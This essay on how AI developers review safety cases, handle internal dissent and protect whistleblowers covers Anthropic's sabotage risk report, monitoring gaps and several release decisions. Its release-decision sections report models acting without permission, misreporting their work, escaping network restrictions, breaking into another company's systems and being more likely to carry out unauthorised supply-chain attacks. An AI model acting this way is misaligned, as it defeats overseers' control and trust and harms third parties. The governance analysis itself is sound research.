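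None of the three arguments was strong enough to stand alone. Without monitoring, current models "can just do a lot of quite scary things", Bowman said. He was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare lapses. No frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed for a compelling case about control. The document instead described nine routes to catastrophe, much like the eight in the August 2026 report, and defended a few dozen smaller claims about why each route was unlikely.

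The Stress-Testing Team had access to the same information as Bowman and colleagues. According to Bowman, the team checked the facts, analysed many of the results independently and wrote what was essentially a critique. It accepted the central conclusion that the risk was very low, but disagreed with some of the framing. Bowman and colleagues say that this review and a separate one by METR both raised doubts about parts of the reasoning and evidence. They largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

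Anthropic says the drafting and the two reviews together led to several changes. The authors substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen. The company also changed how it trains models, to make their written reasoning a more faithful and easily monitored guide to their behaviour. The drafting also revealed practical problems. Bowman cited a file permissions issue that nobody had been tracking, although two or three of the nine routes depended on it.

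It is hard to tell how much of this was due to Ziegler and Hubinger. At least one important problem came to light only when METR asked about it. Anthropic acknowledged that its training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning, and that staff had miscommunicated about this internally. Several months of work by insiders had not cleared up the misunderstanding, even though tests of whether the model could hide what it was doing relied on that reasoning.

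The edits made after the reviews mostly clarified the existing situation and did not add safeguards. An appendix listed possible new ones. One was to monitor AI agents across most of the company's internal systems, which Anthropic estimated could cut the risk by more than a factor of ten if the monitor could also stop the model. Another was to build monitors that staff could easily attach to experimental agents, which often had more power and less supervision than standard tools. So when Anthropic's August 2026 report showed that monitoring was still thin outside the common coding tools, the company had known about the problem for ten months.

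The pilot was also an easy test of internal criticism because the reviewers could not have delayed a launch, even by rejecting the report's conclusion. That conclusion had no formal role under Anthropic's policy at the time, and the report, which took about six months, came out roughly five months after the model.

Anthropic has continued the practice. It gave the Stress-Testing Team the redacted passages of its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review. Anthropic planned to publish the report shortly after the model's launch.

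### Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic's current policy sets out four steps for approving a risk report:

1. The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise it, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any development or release plans that depend on it.
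4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The last step gives the critics some protection, because executives who follow the policy cannot overrule an objection without the directors finding out, but the directors find out after the decision. The policy requires the board and the Trust to approve in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic may use the critics' comments to improve the report, but the policy does not require the authors to answer each criticism.

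Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has duties that can conflict. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear, proposes changes to it and receives reports that the company has broken it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024. Someone that senior can get things done, but may also have to judge safety objections to research he helped direct. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff complain to at least one other executive, who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must also be able to take it to a board member.

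These steps also follow the schedule of risk reports rather than model releases. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the officer must still approve the relevant decisions. But the policy does not explicitly require the full round of staff criticism before every release.

Many employees can check the finished report. At least 200 receive the unredacted text, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal cuts. If an executive deliberately misdescribed a safeguard, the readers would include colleagues who may have built it. This check works best for factual errors. Employees can confirm that a monitor exists, but they may all lack the time to work out how often it would miss an attack.

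### Who decides elsewhere?

OpenAI's main internal check is its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the group assesses whether the safeguards reduce a model's risks enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides and may reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would have authority to halt a release. On paper, this gives OpenAI's directors more explicit power to stop a release than Anthropic's policy gives its board.

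Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework requires a safety case once a model reaches a critical capability level. The company can make the model generally available only after an internal governance body judges the case adequate. The framework names several bodies that might review such decisions, including an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder. Such a council can refuse approval, but its members are senior people at the company whose product they would delay.

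Meta's 2025 framework is less specific. Research and product teams review the remaining risk, with help from other specialists as needed. A leadership team can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

All three companies therefore have somebody who can say no. But none of them commits, at least in these published frameworks, to appointing people to argue against the safety case and publishing what they write. A committee that weighs a recommendation may ask hard questions, but it mostly sees the evidence that the model's developers and testers bring.

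### Would an internal auditor help?

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed that AI developers borrow an arrangement common in banks and other large companies. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022) assigns responsibility for risk to three groups:

- The first line is the researchers and product teams who build and deploy the models. They are responsible for managing the risks they create.
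- The second line is made up of specialists in safety, risk and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

In the "three lines of defense" model, research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Schuett argues that adopting this model in AI companies would expose risks that each team assumes another is handling, and would give directors a source of information other than the executives they supervise. He acknowledges that there is little good empirical evidence that the model works, even though companies in many industries use it.

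In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett proposes that these companies set up internal audit teams. Internal auditors are employees, but they are organisationally independent of senior management and usually report to the board's audit committee. In well-run companies the committee also has a say in appointing, paying and dismissing the chief auditor, so an executive cannot easily punish an unwelcome finding. Schuett suggests the auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. He thinks internal audit might not be enough, but calls it an obvious first step.

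Anthropic already has parts of this structure. The researchers who train models belong to the first line, and the Stress-Testing Team fills the role of the second. In its policy, Anthropic also commits to an internal review of compliance, but the policy does not specify who conducts the review or whether they report to the board. Schuett's proposal would mainly add that reporting line to the board.

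An auditor could not have settled whether Claude Opus 4 could hide its reasoning, because that is a research question. But many of the failures that AI companies have themselves reported are more ordinary, such as the warning sign that nobody at OpenAI escalated in May 2026. Auditors in other industries routinely check whether warnings reach the right person. Auditors of AI companies would have to work much faster, because an annual audit might cover several generations of models.

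### Can employees criticise a company they partly own?

AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, and an internal reviewer's pay and promotion depend on the company whose work they criticise. If a reviewer holds $5 million in shares and delaying a launch would reduce the company's value by 2%, a successful objection would cost the reviewer $100,000. The shares would also lose value if an unsafe model caused a disaster, but the loss from a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while the disaster might never happen.

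Anthropic requires that neither its outside reviewers nor anyone above them in their organisation have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The company could hardly apply the same rule to its own employees, so an internal review should count for less than an equally thorough external one.

The pilot offers some evidence that this bias did not determine the result. METR, which Bowman said had no financial relationship with Anthropic, agreed that the risk was very low. But the two reviews were not fully independent, because METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses that Anthropic gave METR a draft of the internal one. The model had also already been released, so the reviewers had much less to lose by objecting than they would have just before a launch.

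Insiders also have advantages that outsiders would struggle to match. Bowman said that gathering information for the report meant talking to hundreds of people to find out who would notice a model behaving strangely and how quickly they would respond. An employee can ask colleagues these questions over lunch. Banning shareholders from internal review would probably exclude most of the people who know where the weak points are.

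The objection is therefore a good reason to discount an internal reviewer's approval, but not to ignore their criticisms. An employee who reports a serious flaw is acting against their financial interest, which makes the report more believable. Companies can also reduce the bias without excluding reviewers who own shares, by having reviewers report to the board, as Schuett proposes for auditors, and by publishing their criticism under their names, as Anthropic did with the pilot.

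### When internal findings stopped a release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explaining why. She said the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up before finishing a task, but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised or for telling them accurately what work it had done.

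GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, or used external tools when that could be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, but The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, did not say which ones. The two problems may be connected. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain told The Wall Street Journal that it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. OpenAI planned to investigate the problems and keep refining the underlying model.

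Delays are more common than cancellations. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, one that anyone could download and run. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman, the chief executive, saying the company needed more safety tests because it could not take the model back after release. OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version fell short of the "High" level, and OpenAI released the model in August.

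A year later, OpenAI could not rule out, after internal tests, that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the cancelled model, had "critical" cyberattack capabilities. The company delayed the release, expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It released the model less than a month later. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level and said it had significantly strengthened the protections.

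In all three cases, the decisive findings came from testing the model. None of the companies has publicly described a case in which critics of a written safety argument stopped a release.

### Why a cancelled model says little about the others

Suppose a developer prepares several models, two of which are unsafe. A strong internal review catches each unsafe model 90% of the time, a weak one catches each 30% of the time, and neither ever cancels a safe model. The strong review would cancel at least one model 99% of the time, and the weak one 51% of the time. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of review equally likely, and then learned that at least one model had been cancelled, should be 66% confident that the review is strong. But if the review is weak, there is an 82% chance that the other unsafe model went on sale.

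These numbers are invented, and they may overstate how informative the case of GPT-6.1 Astra is. An agent that ignores instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so even a company that cared little about catastrophic risk might have held it back. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Another misbehaving model would have been unusually embarrassing at the time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that eight days earlier, a different OpenAI model had got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. The company's internal review would face a harder test if a model with no substitute had a dangerous ability that customers would never notice.

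A worse safety result doesn't always stop a release. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as stronger safeguards around the released model, but outsiders cannot tell from one cancellation what separates the models OpenAI releases from those it cancels.

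Cancelling a release also does not remove the risk inside the company, because the developer can still use the model to write code or run experiments. Anthropic's pilot report concentrated on models working within Anthropic or a major government, on the reasoning that a misaligned model would have the most power there.

OpenAI could make its decision more informative by naming the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on and publishing every recent model's scores on both, including the models it released. Outsiders could then see whether the company had applied the same standard before or had adopted it only when the pressure was greatest.

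## Does appointing a critic improve a group's decisions?

In most laboratory experiments, groups with an appointed critic decide somewhat better than groups that talk until they agree. A colleague who sincerely disagrees seems to help more than one told to disagree. Outside the laboratory, appointed critics have sometimes failed badly. An Israeli intelligence unit warned of trouble in 2023, but its warnings changed nothing, and the independent adviser for a British military aircraft did not ask the questions that might have saved the aircraft.

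### Telling someone to disagree

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup criticizes a proposal without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also draw up a rival plan based on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. Researchers often compare both methods with consensus, in which members talk freely and look for a decision they can all accept.

David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan tested all three methods in a 1986 laboratory study of business strategy. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out the assumptions behind them. But people in the consensus groups were more satisfied, more accepting of the decision and more eager to keep working together. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*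 (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) reported a similar pattern among middle managers, so the benefit is not limited to students.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that devil's advocacy worked better than the "expert" approach, in which decision-makers work from a single recommendation from specialist staff. Executives at a company without critics receive safety reports in roughly this way, so the comparison is relevant, but the expert approach is easy to improve on.

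By 2019 there were 52 studies of these methods. In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. He also noted that the experiments left out leadership. Students in an experiment can play devil's advocate without criticising someone who decides their promotions.

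*A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* found no benefit from either method over unstructured discussion. But its 72 undergraduates worked in only 12 groups, four per condition, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

The drawbacks of appointing a critic are mostly lost time and goodwill. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion but had more personal conflict. Some bad feeling is acceptable in a safety review, since its purpose is to find mistakes, but the review would be less effective if annoyed colleagues stopped telling the critics where to look.

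### When the critic is only playing a part

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to play the dissenter. She describes two experiments on this in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In one experiment, participants sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. They all favoured a low figure. Each participant saw scripted messages that appeared to come from three colleagues. Two agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, sincerely argued for a high figure, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used the same arguments.

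Participants then wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending their own position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports the other experiment, which tested whether a more convincing advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Some groups did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, some knew that she disagreed with what she was saying, and others knew that she believed it. None of these advocates made a significant difference to the number or quality of the solutions, but a dissenter whom nobody had asked to play the part did.

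Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change her mind. They can answer her objections to their own satisfaction without seriously considering that they might be wrong, and may then feel that their plan has survived a test. People also have a good reason to discount an advocate. She would have criticised any plan, so her objections are weak evidence against this one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even the advocate known to believe her own arguments had no effect.

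These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anyone reached the right decision, so they are compatible with the earlier results. A devil's advocate may fail to make anyone more open-minded and still improve a decision by making the group discuss it in a more orderly way.

### What real disagreement adds

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real and staged disagreement among 201 employees and managers. Groups of three tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. Having members who favoured different options from the start did more to prevent this than using a devil's advocate, and the groups' level of confidence partly explained the difference.

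A later experiment used a decision with a right answer. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, the researchers gave each member only a misleading part of this information, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad, and each rival had four good and two bad. These groups could identify the best candidate only by combining what their members knew.

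The researchers asked the students for their own first choices and used these to form the groups.

| Group at the start of the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

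Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed from the start, and mentioned 71% of the available information instead of 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, members told each other whom they preferred and ended the discussion without mentioning any of the information.

The evidence that disagreement helps a group whose members are all wrong is fragile. If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had succeeded, the difference between 7% and 26% would no longer have been statistically significant. Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit in the 1985 experiment that introduced this kind of task, where 12% of divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of agreeing ones. It is much clearer that groups benefit from having a member who is right.

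Real and staged disagreement may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that had to decide repeatedly whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups tended to persist less when they had both members who really disagreed and a devil's advocate.

Studies of working teams are less encouraging. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) combined results from 268 samples and found a slightly negative correlation between disagreement about the work and performance (−0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1). The correlation varied greatly between settings, typically from −0.48 to 0.30, and was more negative where disagreement about the work went along with personal friction. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg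 and Miller, 2018) reviewed 78 articles and concluded that disagreement over strategy among top managers harms their companies.

Correlations like these can't show that disagreement caused the poor performance, because people in failing teams have more to argue about. Most also concern the overall performance of a team or company, which depends on how well people carry out decisions together as well as on how good the decisions are. Still, a company should not expect better decisions just because its staff argue more.

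### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, every member of a group acts as a critic. Before a project begins, they imagine that it has already failed and write down why. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) presents the method as a way to make it safe for knowledgeable people to voice their worries. Someone who privately doubts the plan can say so as part of the exercise without seeming disloyal. A premortem may avoid some of the problems with devil's advocacy, since at least some of the objections are likely to be sincere.

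Advocates of the method often claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying reasons for it. That figure comes from a 1989 laboratory study, which did not follow real projects to see whether fewer failed.

*The premortem*, by Collins, summarises a more direct test, a 2010 experiment in which Veinott and colleagues asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. But when the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

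Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is worse than people thought, and the experiment could not show whether it was. The recovery in confidence could be justified, if the solutions were good, or it could be the false reassurance that worried Nemeth. A company that used a premortem on a safety argument would have to check that the fixes worked before regaining confidence in the argument.

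### The unit whose job was to contradict

Israeli intelligence did not expect Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. The following year, after an official inquiry, military intelligence set up a department to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. According to Al Majalla, the department's nickname, Ifcha Mistabra, comes from an Aramaic saying that means "the opposite turned out to be true".

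Nearly fifty years later, the department's head reportedly gave the kind of warning the department was meant to provide. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, citing Israel's Channel 12, reports four warnings in the three weeks before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. They included two letters, sent in late September to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government, that challenged the prevailing assessment and warned that Hamas could soon start a confrontation.

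The warnings did not change that assessment in time. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* describes the prevailing view of Hamas as an article of faith among senior officials, and adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) also treats the silencing of dissent as a cause of the failure. However, much of the public account comes from leaks, and the leakers chose what to release.

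A unit whose job is to contradict will struggle to be credible if it often warns of attacks that never come. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of an attack in any given month, and the unit would warn in 80% of the months in which one was coming. If it also warns in 10% of quiet months, the chance of an attack after a warning is about 7%, which is enough to justify precautions. If it argues the opposite case so often that it warns in 60% of quiet months, the chance after a warning is only 1.3%. We would need to know how often the unit had given false warnings to judge whether officials were unreasonable not to listen in 2023.

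Critics who are free to agree therefore have more influence when they object. An organisation can help by asking them what they really believe and how sure they are, and by keeping a record of how often they turn out to be right.

### The adviser who did not ask

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, said in a later speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes. The crew could not reach the part of the aircraft that was on fire, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

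The Nimrod had a safety case, which should have found the danger. BAE Systems drew up the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the safety case the best opportunity to catch serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

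The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry, which called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the inquiry compared the exercise to archaeology, because the people involved searched old design documents for evidence that the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for ways in which it was not. QinetiQ and the ministry "did not ask some intelligent questions".

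They had a reason to ask, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished. The inquiry said this should have been a wake-up call.

Unlike the Israeli unit, which disagreed but could not persuade anyone, QinetiQ was called an independent adviser but did not do the job. Anyone who knew only that the Nimrod had a safety case and an independent adviser would have been reassured without good reason. The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations and agreed to create a new independent airworthiness authority, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009, *Nimrod Review*).

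### What an appointed critic seems to need

Using critics who really disagree has the most experimental support. A company could ask its staff privately, before any meeting, whether they accept a safety argument, and then choose critics from among those who do not. The evidence is less clear on whether giving these critics a formal role helps. Nemeth found that a formal role removed the benefit of sincere disagreement, while Greitemeyer and colleagues got their best results when critics had both. Internal reviewers at AI companies may be a different case, since a company can appoint them to look for flaws but leave them free to approve the argument. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

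**Access to the raw evidence** may matter even more. In the pilot-selection task, every group with full information chose correctly, a far better result than any kind of disagreement produced. A critic who sees only a finished safety case can find gaps in its logic but will struggle to find a hazard it omits.

**A duty to answer** has little direct experimental support, but the Israeli case shows what can happen without an effective one. The student experiments may have created a similar duty by accident, because the pilot-selection groups had to decide unanimously and so could not finish until they had won over the dissenter or changed their own minds. Most critics inside organisations have no veto. A rule that executives must reply in writing to each serious objection is weaker than a veto, but would make objections harder to ignore.

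**Timing** matters because people defend what they have already chosen. BAE Systems and the ministry were assessing an aircraft that had been in service for decades, and grounding it would have been far more disruptive than changing a design on paper. An AI company would do better to consult its critics before it announces a launch date, while the plan is still easy to change.

### From student groups to AI companies

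The experiments are good evidence about how people handle disagreement in a short discussion, but weaker evidence about whether a critic would stop an unsafe release. The students who chose a pilot were paid €9 and entered in a draw for music vouchers if they were right. They also knew that one candidate was clearly the best. People at an AI company have no known correct answer to check a safety argument against, and those deciding on a release may have large sums at stake and years of work behind them.

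The military cases involve real institutions and high stakes, but they became famous because they ended in disaster. Disasters that a critic prevents rarely lead to an inquiry. The cases therefore show how appointed critics can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

The Nimrod is still the closest parallel, because AI developers also write safety cases and may likewise be tempted to assume that a system is "safe anyway". Suppose a company has released twelve models without a catastrophe. Even if every release carried the same risk, that record would not rule out a risk as high as 22% per release at the usual 95% confidence level. A new model may also be more capable than the previous twelve, which would make their record even less reassuring.

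## Can employees disagree openly and change the outcome?

Many employees of frontier developers criticise their companies in public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to punish staff who report safety concerns. There is much less evidence that using a formal channel has changed a decision about a model. The changes visible to outsiders in 2024 and 2026 mostly followed press coverage, petitions and resignations.

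### What a dissent system needs

In an adversarial review, the company chooses its critics. Structured dissent is for everyone else, including the engineer who happens to notice that a safeguard is switched off. A working system has five parts:

- a channel that staff know about and can use anonymously
- more than one recipient, so that a complaint does not end with the person it is about
- a duty to answer, ideally in writing and by a deadline
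- protection from reprisal, including poor performance reviews and lost promotions as well as dismissal
- a route outside the company, such as a regulator, in case the inside route fails

Most of these measures help employees speak, but only the duty to answer and the outside route put much pressure on the decision. A company with an excellent anonymous hotline can still ignore every call. Only a record of decisions can show whether dissent changes anything, because rules and staff surveys just show whether employees can speak.

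### The agreements that kept former employees quiet

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the terms.

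In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the dangers they feared did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open debate. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

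The last request is the hardest to grant. The signers accepted that some information must stay confidential, but if a company alone decides what is confidential, it can hide an embarrassing safety failure.

### What the companies promise now

In July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier developer to have published its whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), which campaigns for such policies and supports whistleblowers. Anthropic has since published its rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

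| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Anonymous or named reports that the company may have broken its scaling policy | A manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline, for misconduct and AI safety concerns |
| More than one recipient | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive, and a board member if the report is about the officer | Yes, as above |
| Duty to answer | Investigate promptly, record the findings and update the board every quarter | Separate procedures for misconduct and for safety concerns |
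| Protection | A promise to protect people who report | A ban on harassment and retaliation |
| Outside route | No non-disparagement clause may stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly | An acknowledged right to report to government agencies |

Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board must include reports that the company investigated and found to be wrong, which makes it harder for an executive to hide a report. Anthropic must also promptly tell the board about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. In February 2026 it added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

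But these rules cover breaches of the policy, and a safety judgement can be wrong without breaching it. Suppose an engineer thinks a risk is moderate, but the risk report rates it as low. If the company followed its procedures, the engineer has no violation to report. The engineer can comment on the draft, but nobody has to reply. The AI Whistleblower Initiative also notes that the published rules leave out other legal violations and misconduct, which Anthropic handles under policies it had not made public.

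As written, OpenAI's policy is broader because it makes "AI Safety Concerns" a separate category from misconduct, so an employee can use it to say that a lawful decision is dangerous.

Other developers publish less. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. The AI Whistleblower Initiative listed Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that had not published theirs. Google and Meta do have public codes of conduct that forbid retaliation against staff who report suspected violations, but these cover general misconduct, not disagreements about whether a model is safe.

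An internal promise is also weaker than a legal right. In its analysis of OpenAI's policy, the AI Whistleblower Initiative explains that such policies usually give employees nothing they can enforce in court, and that American technology companies normally reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. The group cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up about nine in ten cases even if every route were equally dangerous.

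None of these documents shows whether reports change decisions. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, noted that no major AI company released figures on how well its channels worked. Anthropic's board now receives much of this information every quarter, so the company could publish a summary with little extra work.

### What California law protects

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into law. Frontier developers may not punish covered employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess,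 manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who find a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

The act covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. They must respond to a report but don't have to change anything, so a company could comply by writing back that it had looked into the matter and disagreed.

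An employee who sues must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard helps employees, who can rarely prove what their managers were thinking. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a case from January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

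The act does not protect disclosures to journalists or private safety organisations. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that he knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. Such a law could let an employee hand valuable secrets to any sympathetic organisation and claim protection. The drawback of leaving these disclosures unprotected is that safety groups may understand a technical warning much better than a prosecutor would.

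A bipartisan whistleblower bill in Congress would protect current and former employees and contractors. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Information reports that AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out.

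### Why OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety and had spoken freely about their fears. On September 11, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy that he was allowed to say so (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). Wang co-wrote the 2020 report that urged developers to make verifiable claims.

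Part of the background was a disagreement about whether future models should still write out the reasoning that safety staff monitor. Over the summer, some AI company employees discussed designs that could think for longer while writing down less. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot see. Balesni said he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and said OpenAI had authorised him to.

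Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. He said he had warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property, and agreed to a limited inquiry. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs.

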